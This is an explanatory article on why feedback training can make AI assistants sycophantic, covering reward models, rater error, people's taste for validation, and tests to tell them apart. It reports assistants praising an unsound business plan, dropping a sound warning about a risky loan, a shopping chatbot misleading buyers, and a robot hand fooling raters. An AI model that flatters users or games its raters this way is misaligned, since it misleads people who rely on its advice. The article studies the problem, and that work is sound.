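# Real preference for validation in AI feedback training, as distinct from rater error

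## What are the three reasons a rater might reward an AI for agreeing?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. After this stage, a model will often continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further, first on examples of questions with good answers and then on judgments of its own answers. Training on judgments is called feedback training, and it makes the model more likely to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

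Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the person asking, even when a correction would have helped that person more. Assistants trained on these comparisons can learn to agree too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning unwarranted validation that the assistant offers because it pleases people. Two familiar explanations are that the raters made a mistake or that they had no way to check the answer. A third is that they like being agreed with, praised or understood, and choose accordingly. All three lead to the same recorded choice and so to the same training, but they differ on whether that training reflects what people want.

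### How feedback training works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the first model against the reward model.

Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users casting a vote, usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. For example, a user wants to leave her job and start a lunch-delivery service for offices, and she asks for comments on her business plan. The plan leaves out the drivers' wages, and once she counts them, every delivery loses money. In answer A, the assistant calls the idea original and the planning impressive, and tells her she is ready to launch. The rater picks this over answer B, in which the assistant points out the missing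 wages and suggests that she rework her prices before she resigns.

Some developers ask raters for more than a choice between two answers. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, though the developers reduced it to A or B before training. Companies also gather votes during ordinary use, by showing two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under one. The reward model receives the choice but not the rater's reason for it.

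That reward model is usually a language model too, with an extra output that returns a single number for a request and an answer. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry rule, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

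Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers usually do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If 100 raters see the two comments on the business plan and 70 pick A, the best fit for that pair gives A a 70% chance of being chosen. A's score is then higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and this gap depends only on how many raters picked each comment.

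The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A high score therefore means that raters tend to pick such an answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is correct. Lambert points out that one answer in a pair still wins when both are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents the rule as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values are literally numbers on a scale.

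In the last step, the assistant answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgment. No person needs to look at these answers. If enough comparisons turned out like the one about the lunch service, the assistant can learn to be warm about plans that no rater has seen.

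### What counts as validation

Validation means affirming a person's claims, actions, feelings or self-image, whether or not they deserve it. Answer A includes more than one kind of validation in a few lines.

Telling her that she is ready to launch endorses an action, whereas accepting that offices in her town want delivered lunches would have meant agreeing with a claim. The assistant can endorse the action without saying whether her beliefs are true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes a similar case. A user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, brushes off a warning, and asks only for help finding a good rate. The assistant replies that the user has clearly thought this through, and suggests lenders. Its fault is that it dropped a sound objection because the user pushed back, even though the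 user gave no new argument. The advice on lenders may still be accurate.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise from agreement. A model agrees when it adopts the user's position, and praises when it rates the position, the work or the person highly. An assistant could call the lunch plan impressive and still dispute its forecasts. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found that assistants of the time commented more favourably on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

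An assistant can also offer comfort by acknowledging a feeling, as in "Leaving a steady job is frightening," which takes no view of the plan. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's well-being, warns that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to conflate empathy with endorsement. Comfort can also be a problem even when it endorses no false belief. In an example from *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a user is furious with a colleague, and the assistant feeds the anger by replying that anyone would be just as angry.

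Feeling understood is more an effect on the user than a feature of the text. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied people who wanted personal advice. They distinguish emotional support (understanding and care) from esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths) and informational support (practical advice and new perspectives). An accurate summary of the lunch plan might make its author feel understood even if hard criticism followed.

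*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which draws on three samples totalling 877 people, divides sycophancy into excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Excitement was associated with a favourable view of the AI and obsequiousness with an unfavourable one, while the result for uncritical agreement was ambiguous. Someone who enjoys validation may therefore like some forms of it and dislike others.

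Agreement is also often correct. If the business plan had been sound, A's encouragement could well have been the better answer, and choosing it would have shown good judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore sort users' claims by how well the evidence supports them before counting any agreement as a fault. They label claims as valid, partly valid, unsupported, contested or refuted, and set aside matters of faith or values and private experiences that no outsider can check ("My boss yelled at me today"). They also weigh the harm from errors in both directions. Wrongly agreeing may help a user lose a lot of money, while wrongly objecting may damage confidence the user was entitled to or, in a bad case, talk someone out of a correct medical decision. We can learn little from how often raters choose the agreeing answer unless we know how often the users were right.

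### Three reasons for one choice

The lunch plan was not sound, and A won all the same.

Rater error is a preference based on a false belief about an answer's quality that the rater could have corrected. The rater skims the plan, doesn't notice that it leaves out wages, and thinks A is the sounder comment. If someone points out the omission, the rater switches to B. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists ordinary causes: too little time, fading attention, and pay per example, which gives raters a motive to cut corners. When many raters share a misconception, hiring more raters does not cancel out the errors. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

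Unverifiability means that a rater cannot tell which answer is right, however careful they are. Suppose a plan depends on a forecast of 300 subscribers by spring. Answer A accepts the forecast and answer B doubts it, but the rater has no way to find out which is right. A survey by Casper and colleagues cites a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. It learned instead to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because they saw only flat images and could not tell the difference. Raters can also miss errors when they have all the information. In a 2022 experiment reported in the same survey, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. It is hard to say how many of those errors were beyond the checkers and how many they simply overlooked, so there is no sharp line between unverifiability and rater error. *When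 Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a theoretical limit. Even if a developer knows what the raters cannot see, their feedback may fit several different accounts of what they want, with nothing in the data to decide between them.

These two reasons can explain some preferences for agreeing answers without any desire for validation. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers that endorsed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it, without letting them look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the misconceptions were someone else's, the pleasure of being agreed with is unlikely to have influenced the workers, unless they happened to share them.

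A rater with a taste for validation values it for its own sake and would choose it even with full information about the answer's quality. Such a rater has read the lunch plan closely, seen that the wages are missing and knows that B is the better assessment, but still picks A because at that moment they value the approval more than the criticism. This is easiest to imagine when the rater wrote the plan, and datasets differ on that point. In Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, real users vote on the answers. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, so they had to imagine a stake they may not have felt. Lambert reports that practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers, a question that arises from concern about sycophancy.

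Some users say they like validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who attributes the AI's flattery to their own preference, "because I prefer significant affirmation". In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a majority chose an affirming assistant over a neutral one and a challenging one, and their reasons had more to do with feeling understood than with the quality of the advice. Neither finding shows that people would have made the same choice if they had known the advice was worse. Distinguishing a real preference from an error requires a test designed for that purpose.

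A single choice can have more than one of these reasons. A user who enjoys the praise in A may check the plan less closely because of it, so that a taste for praise leads to an error. A user who cannot judge the forecast may choose whichever answer is nicer to read. A's lead in the reward model is 0.85 whether 60 of the 70 raters who chose it missed the wages and 10 saw the gap but wanted the encouragement anyway, or all 70 saw it.

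### When the reward may be right

When raters make a mistake, the reward does not match what they want. They wanted a sound comment on the plan, but the reward model scores a pleasant one higher. More time or better-qualified raters should reduce this mismatch. The same mismatch occurs when raters cannot check the answer, but it is harder to fix because someone has to supply the knowledge they lack. None of these remedies changes a preference for validation, because a rater with that preference already knows about the wages and would choose A again.

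In that case the higher score for A may be accurate. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to revealed preference theory, the economic idea that people's choices show what they want, and by that standard the reward model is working as intended. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) contrast this with tasks such as programming, where a test can check the result and a reward that favours bad answers has been wrongly specified. A reward model trained on preferences ought to reflect the people who supplied them, so they call a lean towards agreement "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

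We can't be sure the rating is accurate, because a choice between two answers is weak evidence of what somebody wants overall. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) argues that what people say they want from AI can differ from what they prefer while using it. The woman with the lunch plan might pick A in the evening and say the next morning that she would rather have heard about the wages. Her reflective preference, which is what she would want, or want to want, after informed consideration, could be for B. It could also be for A, since people sometimes want encouragement and know that they want it. More careful raters would not settle whether an AI should satisfy that wish.

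## Why would people value agreement for its own sake?

Someone who picks a flattering comment on their business plan over one they know is better must be getting something besides advice. Psychologists usually propose that the motive is self-enhancement, the desire to see oneself in a good light. If that were the only motive, everyone would like praise, including people who think poorly of themselves.

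William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued since the 1980s for a competing motive, self-verification. He thinks people want others to confirm their firmly held views of themselves, even unflattering ones. Stable self-views help people predict how others will treat them and give them a sense that things are as they should be. A confident person gets both self-enhancement and self-verification from praise, but someone who thinks she is disorganised should prefer to hear that others think so too.

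### Liking praise and believing it

In one experiment, participants thought aloud into a tape recorder while choosing between an evaluator who had judged them favourably and one who had judged them unfavourably. Swann (1997) quotes a participant with low self-esteem who liked the favourable evaluation but doubted it was correct, and chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". He concludes that praise attracts people immediately, whatever they think of themselves, and that they prefer confirming feedback only once they have compared the praise with their self-view.

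Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, compared the two motives across the available studies. They measured self-enhancement as a general preference for positive feedback, and self-verification as the extent to which that preference depended on a person's self-view. Both are correlations, so 0 means no effect. In 25 studies of how feedback made people feel, self-enhancement was stronger (0.29, against 0.13 for self-verification). In 38 studies of how people evaluated the feedback, such as whether they thought it accurate, self-verification was stronger (0.30, against 0.18 for self-enhancement). In 19 studies where people chose which feedback or evaluator they wanted, the two were nearly even (0.22 for self-enhancement and 0.25 for self-verification). Someone comparing two AI answers reacts to them emotionally, evaluates them and chooses between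 them all at once, so we can't always tell from a vote which motive was behind it.

The kind of feedback people want also depends on the subject. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, found that people with high and low self-esteem alike preferred to hear about their strengths. The same people sought unfavourable feedback about what they considered their weaknesses. Wanting unfavourable feedback is different from wanting harsh treatment. People with low self-esteem are as likely as anyone to be hurt by pointless negativity, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Work of psychologist featured in Washington Post* (2007).

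Too much praise can put off even people who think well of themselves. Kwang and Swann describe a study of married couples in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them either negatively or extremely positively. They find that self-verification is strongest in secure relationships, such as many marriages, and that people seem to abandon it when they risk rejection. Users run little risk of being rejected by an AI assistant, so if the same pattern holds there, they have little reason to put up with praise that does not fit them.

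Some people value agreement with their self-image, which may mean agreeing that they are bad at something. An assistant that told an insecure writer her essay was brilliant would be praising her but disagreeing with how she sees herself.

### Choosing what to read

People also want agreement with their opinions and decisions. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants in total, of selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that supports what one already thinks or does. In a typical study, participants stated an opinion or made a decision, such as whether a defendant in a mock trial was guilty. They then chose what to read from a list of titles or abstracts, half of which supported their position.

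On average, participants preferred supporting material by 0.36 standard deviations, which Hart and colleagues call a moderate effect. This is equivalent to odds of 1.92, meaning people were almost twice as likely to select supporting material as opposing material. The preference was stronger among people with little confidence in their position (0.45) than among those with a lot (0.23), as one would expect if people seek support partly because they feel unable to answer a challenge.

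People may also prefer supporting articles because they expect them to be more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't explain one of the results well. The preference was 0.40 when the opposing material came from experts and 0.01 when it came from novices or peers, whereas someone who only wanted the truth should have been more interested in the experts' objections. Hart and colleagues take this as evidence of defensiveness, since weak objections aren't threatening. However, the studies that offered expert opposition nearly always offered expert support too, so some participants may have been seeking good arguments for their own side rather than avoiding good arguments against it.

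In the few groups where opposing material was more useful, for example because participants were about to debate the issue, the preference for material they agreed with reversed to −0.39. Albarracín gave the University of Illinois News Bureau the example of buyers who love a house and still have it inspected.

Most of these groups were university students in laboratories, and they usually chose articles by title without having read them, whereas a rater sees both answers before choosing. The studies are therefore better evidence that people avoid unwelcome information than that they still prefer validation after reading the alternative.

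Sometimes people want good news rather than agreement. *When Freedom of Choice Leads to Bias*, a study of health information, found that people who felt their health was threatened chose reassuring material. It also tentatively suggests that the wish for reassurance may override the wish to defend one's own opinion.

### Feelings in the utility function

Economists describe what someone wants with a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. A simple one for an answer from an AI assistant is

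U = q + w·v

where q is the answer's usefulness, v is how it makes the person feel about herself, and w is the weight she gives that feeling. Take the lunch-delivery plan that left out the drivers' wages. Say the praise has a usefulness of 2 and lifts her feelings by 4, while the criticism has a usefulness of 10 and lowers them by 1. The praise is then worth 2 + 4w and the criticism 10 − w, so she prefers the praise if w is above 1.6. A rater whose w is zero and who picks the praise anyway has misjudged q. A rater whose w is 2 gives the praise 10 and the criticism 8, and has made no mistake.

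The formula also allows for the reversal Hart and colleagues found. If the criticism becomes useful enough, she will choose it, even though she still dislikes hearing it.

Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, worked out what such a person would do with information about her own ability. She chooses between a safe option and an ambitious one, such as a salaried job and her own business, and the ambitious one pays only if she is good enough. Her utility over two periods is

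w·u(F₁) + x₁ + w·u(F₂) + x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the financial results, and F₁ and F₂ are her beliefs about her ability in each period. The function u equals 1 when she believes the ambitious option makes financial sense for her, and 0 when she does not. She cannot just decide to think well of herself, because Köszegi assumes she follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

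She can, however, collect as much free evidence about her ability as she likes before choosing, and decide when to stop. While the evidence suggests she isn't good enough, she keeps looking, since more of it might improve both her decision and her self-image. Once the evidence looks favourable, she may stop, because more of it could damage her self-image. Many people of middling ability will get favourable evidence early by luck and stop there. Too many of them end up believing that they should be ambitious, although each has reasoned correctly from the evidence she saw.

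The same motive may keep her in a salaried job, even when she thinks running a business would be profitable, if the business would reveal more about her ability and she wants to avoid finding out. If she has already tried and done badly, she may keep going at a probable loss in the hope of restoring her self-image. Köszegi also proves that she would rather receive the same information in smaller pieces, because this gives her more chances to stop at a good moment. A conversation with an AI assistant suits this preference because the user can stop after any reply.

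Köszegi's model is better at explaining why she might avoid criticism than why she would choose praise she knows to be wrong. If she has seen that the plan omits the wages, being told it is ready to launch cannot make her believe in it. In the simple formula, v falls to zero if it depends only on what she believes about the plan. If she still prefers validation when she has full information, that preference must come from something else, such as the pleasure of kind words or a belief about herself that the missing wages do not settle (perhaps that she is original, or that someone took her idea seriously).

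Encouragement can also be useful. If praise gives her the energy to fix the prices, that benefit belongs in q, and she could want the praise without valuing validation for its own sake.

### Two explanations of slanted news

Newspaper readers, much like raters, reward some reports over others, and economists have asked why readers might reward a paper for agreeing with them. In one model from the mid-2000s, readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In another from the same period, readers want accurate news but cannot check it, so they treat agreement as a sign of quality.

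Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story by choosing which details to include. A reader's utility from a newspaper is

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

In this formula ū is the basic value of reading the news, P is the paper's price, b is what the reader believes and n is what the paper reports. The slant s is the difference between the report and the data d that the paper received. The reader dislikes slant, by an amount that depends on χ, but also dislikes being contradicted, by an amount that depends on φ. Both penalties grow with the square of the distance, so the report that suits her best is a weighted average of her belief and the data:

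n = [φ / (χ + φ)]·b + [χ / (χ + φ)]·d

A reader might expect the economy to grow by 3% when the data show 1%. If she dislikes departures from the data and departures from her expectation equally, her ideal newspaper reports 2%. If φ, the weight she puts on matching her expectation, were zero, she would want it to report 1%.

Competition doesn't reduce slant if all the readers share a belief. A second newspaper slants exactly as much as the first and the two compete on price, so readers get the same distorted news more cheaply. When readers disagree, competition makes each paper more slanted. A single newspaper that serves everyone slants towards the average belief. Two rivals slant in opposite directions, even beyond the beliefs of the most extreme readers, because papers that differ more have less need to undercut each other's prices. Only a reader who buys both benefits, since the papers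 omit facts but do not invent them, and each prints what the other left out.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents a model in which news is slanted even though readers don't value agreement for its own sake. Readers in the model are unsure which sources are good, and reasonably think better of a source whose reports match what they already expected, which gives sources a reason to slant their reports toward those expectations.

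Someone who wants only the truth can still trust an adviser more for agreeing with her. For example, a woman is 80% sure that her business plan is sound, and she thinks her adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a fraud, who tosses a coin. If the adviser approves the plan, the chance that he is an expert rises from 50% to about 62%, because an expert would approve with probability 0.8 and a fraud with probability 0.5. If he rejects it, the chance falls to about 29%. An adviser who cares about his reputation therefore has a reason to agree even when he knows the client is wrong, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off.

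Suppose she later learns that the plan was unsound. The adviser who approved it must be a fraud, and the chance that the one who rejected it is an expert rises to 67%. An adviser who expects the truth to come out therefore has less reason to flatter her. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant is less severe when readers receive independent evidence about what happened. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant, since readers can check one outlet's report against a rival's.

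Later evidence has less effect on the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. They know how each newspaper slants its stories before they buy it, so they learn nothing new about it when they find out that a story was slanted. Exposure might raise χ, the penalty for slanting, and bring the report closer to the data, but some slant remains as long as φ is above zero.

A rater who cannot check an answer may be like the reader in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, while a rater with a taste for validation is like the reader in Mullainathan and Shleifer's.

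People may also favour a sympathetic source for a reason that involves neither pleasure nor doubts about quality, which Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) call delegation in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. A reader with limited time wants a source that applies her own standard when it decides what to tell her. If she intends to launch her business unless there is a fatal flaw, an adviser who mentions only fatal flaws saves her time, even though he will seem agreeable. Delegation gives her a reason to like selective reporting but not false reporting, which makes the advice less useful. If she enjoys confirmation enough, she may accept falsehoods too. An assistant that leaves out small objections could be serving her wish to delegate or her wish for confirmation, but one that falsely tells her the wages don't matter is not serving her wish to delegate.

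### Praise that everyone gets

People may still value praise after learning that it is automatic, depending on what they enjoy about it. Suppose the woman thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and her assistant praises every sound plan and one in five unsound ones. When it praises hers, she should raise that chance to 83%. If she then learns that it praises every plan, she should return to 50%, because it would have praised hers either way. Under Köszegi's assumptions, such praise does not improve her self-image.

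In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers know a newspaper's slanting policy from the start and still enjoy stories that confirm their beliefs. Gentzkow and colleagues, in their review of such models, also treat this pleasure as separate from the information a report contains.

Swann's account of the sequence suggests that the same person may enjoy praise on first reading and discount it a moment later, when she considers whether it is true. This fits the finding that self-enhancement plays a larger role in feelings and self-verification a larger role in judgments. But the participants in those studies were asking whether the praise fitted them, not whether the evaluator meant it. A confident founder might know that her assistant praises everybody and still think it happens to be right about her.

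If people want deserved approval, rewarding undeserved praise can make that approval less valuable to them. Each vote for a response that praises a bad plan pushes the assistant towards praising more bad plans, and users who notice will learn less from its praise of good ones. A founder with a sound plan then loses the assurance that the assistant's praise could have given her.

A wish for deserved approval is also easy to mistake for an error. A founder who wants her praise to be deserved will switch her preference to the criticism when someone points out the missing wages, just as a rater who had merely overlooked them would. But given two equally accurate comments, she would still choose the one that recognised what she had done well.

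## How can a wish for validation be told apart from a mistake?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the comment that wrongly says the lunch-delivery plan is ready to launch. From these votes alone, a developer can't tell whether the raters overlooked the missing wages or wanted the encouragement. Researchers can learn more by changing what the raters know or what they are asked, and seeing whether the votes change. But every such test depends on assumptions about how people choose, and some raters may have no settled preference.

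### Two explanations of the same votes

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, these votes put the flattering comment's score ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This number is called the log-odds of choosing it, and we can split it into two parts:

log-odds of choosing the flattering comment = d + b

Here d is how much better the rater thinks the flattering comment is as advice, and b is the extra attraction of being validated. Suppose the flattering comment is in fact worse advice, and d would be −0.6 for anyone who knew this.

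Mistaken raters wrongly judge the flattering comment to be better in quality by 0.41, and they give validation no weight (b = 0). Validation-seeking raters correctly judge it to be worse by 0.6 but add 1.01 for validation. Both groups therefore favor the flattering comment by 0.41 and choose it equally often, so collecting more votes on this pair won't tell them apart.

Suppose all the raters are now told about the wages. For the mistaken raters, d drops to −0.6, and they choose the flattering comment about 35% of the time. The validation-seeking raters already knew about the wages, so they still choose it 60% of the time.

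After the correction, the mistaken raters still sometimes vote for flattery, because the rule treats choices as noisy and 0.6 is a modest disadvantage. A few such votes are therefore no evidence of a taste for validation. The researcher has to know the 35% baseline, which she might estimate by showing both comments to well-informed people who have no stake in the plan. If the corrected raters settled at 48%, b would be about 0.5, so roughly half of the 1.01 would come from a wish for validation and the rest from a mistake.

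Telling raters the correct answer helps those who could never have found it just as much as those who didn't look, so it can't distinguish rater error from unverifiability. To separate the two, a researcher could give raters more time and the means to check, without telling them the answer. Only raters who could correct themselves would then change their votes.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

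The correction seems to let us infer raters' preferences from their behaviour alone, but only because we have assumed how raters would respond to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

We can describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only her policy, which is what she does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

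Watching the rater in more situations doesn't help, since the policy already covers all of them, including what she does after a correction. A rater who stays at 60% may want validation and be getting it effectively, or she may want honest criticism but fail to get it, perhaps because she never believes corrections.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and they show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any can be. For example, she might want nothing and act as she does anyway, want exactly what she does and so never make a mistake, or want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time. Each explanation needs little more than a description of her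 behaviour, which any explanation must contain in some form.

A believable explanation of a rater's choices is probably longer because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include differences like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations are longer but do not prove it.

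*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares the problem to choosing between two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice between two accounts of a person's preferences matters, because an assistant that serves a wish for encouragement will behave differently from one that serves a wish for criticism.

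Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls (matches his bet) instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards. She would make the same call in either case, even though the two wishes are opposites.

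Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in practice, we could tell what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. Knowing he had the weaker hand, she would call if she wanted to win money and fold if she wanted to flatter him. Telling raters about the missing wages uses the same idea. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we already make many assumptions when we interpret people this way. They use the term "normative assumptions" for these assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

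### Which assumptions help

Revealed preference theory traditionally assumes what *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* calls "100 percent rationality", so it treats no choice as a mistake. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) allows for mistakes, which it describes as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences.

This suggests the weaker assumption that people choose well once they have the relevant facts. To interpret the rater's vote after the correction, we also have to assume that she understood and believed the correction, and that it did not change how much she likes validation.

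Researchers can also check people's choices against rules those people endorse. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the rule, which suggests that the original choice was a mistake by their own standards. Similarly, a rater could say beforehand whether she wants the more accurate comment to win, then reconsider any vote that broke her rule. If she kept the vote and dropped the rule, a slip would be a less likely explanation.

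*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that the developer knows what raters believe. In its model, a person's rating is the sum of the values she places on the features she thinks are present. Suppose a founder gives 3 points to a comment that praises her and that she believes is sound. We know only that praise and soundness are worth 3 points together, so she might care about either or both. If she then gives 1 point to a comment that praises her but that she knows is unsound, praise must be worth 1 point and soundness 2.

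Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about what she sees are varied enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Feedback training may not meet this condition if raters usually think the comments praising them are sound. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and tentatively propose using large AI models to approximate them.

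### What each test can show

The table gives the share of raters who would choose the flattering comment under several tests, using the same numbers as before.

| What the researcher does | Mistaken raters | Validation-seeking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Only asks for a choice | 60% | 60% |
| Reveals that the critical comment is right | 35% | 60% |
| Offers two comments that raters know are equally accurate, one of them validating | 50% | 73% |
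| Pays for accuracy, which doubles the weight of d | 69% | 45% |
| Reveals that the flattering assistant praises every plan | 50% | 60% |

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of revealing the truth to people who had rated a chatbot's shopping advice. Their 200 participants had requirements for a product, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which items met them. They rated the chatbot out of 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and participants rated the chatbot again.

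One chatbot learned from feedback that a simulated customer gave straight after each conversation. Its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64%. Another learned from feedback given after the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out. Its rating barely moved (3.69 to 3.71), and its regret rate was 23%. Much of the approval for the first chatbot evidently depended on false beliefs. The study isn't evidence of a wish for validation, since the participants wanted a suitable product and the chatbot was misleading them about products, not praising them.

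A correction can also hide a wish for validation, because a founder who enjoys praise only when she believes it or deserves it may switch to the critical comment once she is corrected. Comparing equally accurate comments avoids this problem, as long as the validating comment's praise is deserved.

Paying raters for accuracy should move the two groups in opposite directions. Mistaken raters think the flattering comment is more accurate, so they choose it more often, while validation-seeking raters have a reason to give it up. The table assumes that payment doesn't make anyone read more carefully. If it does, careless raters will notice the missing wages and switch to the critical comment too, and we might wrongly conclude that they had wanted validation.

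Asking raters two questions would be better. A researcher could pay them to say which comment is more accurate, then ask, without payment, which one they would rather receive. A rater who correctly picks the critical comment as more accurate but still asks for the flattering one knows she is giving up accuracy.

Labelling the flatterer tests whether raters treat agreement as a sign of quality. If that was the mistaken raters' only reason for seeing an advantage, the label leaves them no reason to favour either comment. They end up at 50% instead of 35% because the label doesn't show that the other comment is right. The prediction for validation-seeking raters assumes that they enjoy praise even when everybody gets it. Few people would want to admit to choosing "the flatterer", but the label "an assistant that encourages every user" gives them the same information with less embarrassment.

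People often explain their choices badly, so asking raters for their reasons may not settle the question. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare AI answers and justify their choices. Four times per participant, the justification page showed the rejected answer and labelled it as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

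Wu's participants saw the swapped answer on its own, and it responded to a stranger's question. A founder would probably notice more quickly if praise and criticism of her own plan were swapped. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Some of Wu's participants who had not reported the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations were not entirely made up. Still, a rater who says she chose the flattering comment because it was more accurate may be describing how she thinks people ought to choose.

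Asking again a few days later can show whether a choice was a slip or a passing mood. But misconceptions and tastes can both last, so a repeated choice alone doesn't show which one was behind it. If the founder changes her mind, she may have wanted the encouragement when she got the comment and stopped wanting it later.

Finally, people could set the assistant's style before they see any answers. A founder who asks for an encouraging assistant can't be misjudging a particular comment, because there isn't one yet. She may still be mistaken about the style if she thinks an encouraging assistant will warn her about missing wages, so the researcher should tell her the drawbacks of each setting, for example that the encouraging one leaves out one serious flaw in five. Her choice is closer to a reflective preference than a vote is. But some people may ask for candour because it sounds admirable,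 and then vote against candid answers.

### When there is no settled preference

Every explanation so far assumes that the rater wants something, even if she is wrong about how to get it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They sort raters' responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it.
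- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or does not read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though she may not have fully made up her mind.

They give four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with her related attitudes. A founder who really wants validation would choose the encouraging comment again next week. She would choose it whether the researcher asked which comment was "better" or which she would "rather receive", and she would keep using an encouraging assistant when a candid one was available. Fit with related attitudes is harder to judge. Swann and colleagues found that people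 tend to want praise for their strengths and criticism of their weaknesses, so someone may want validation about her ideas but not about her accounts.

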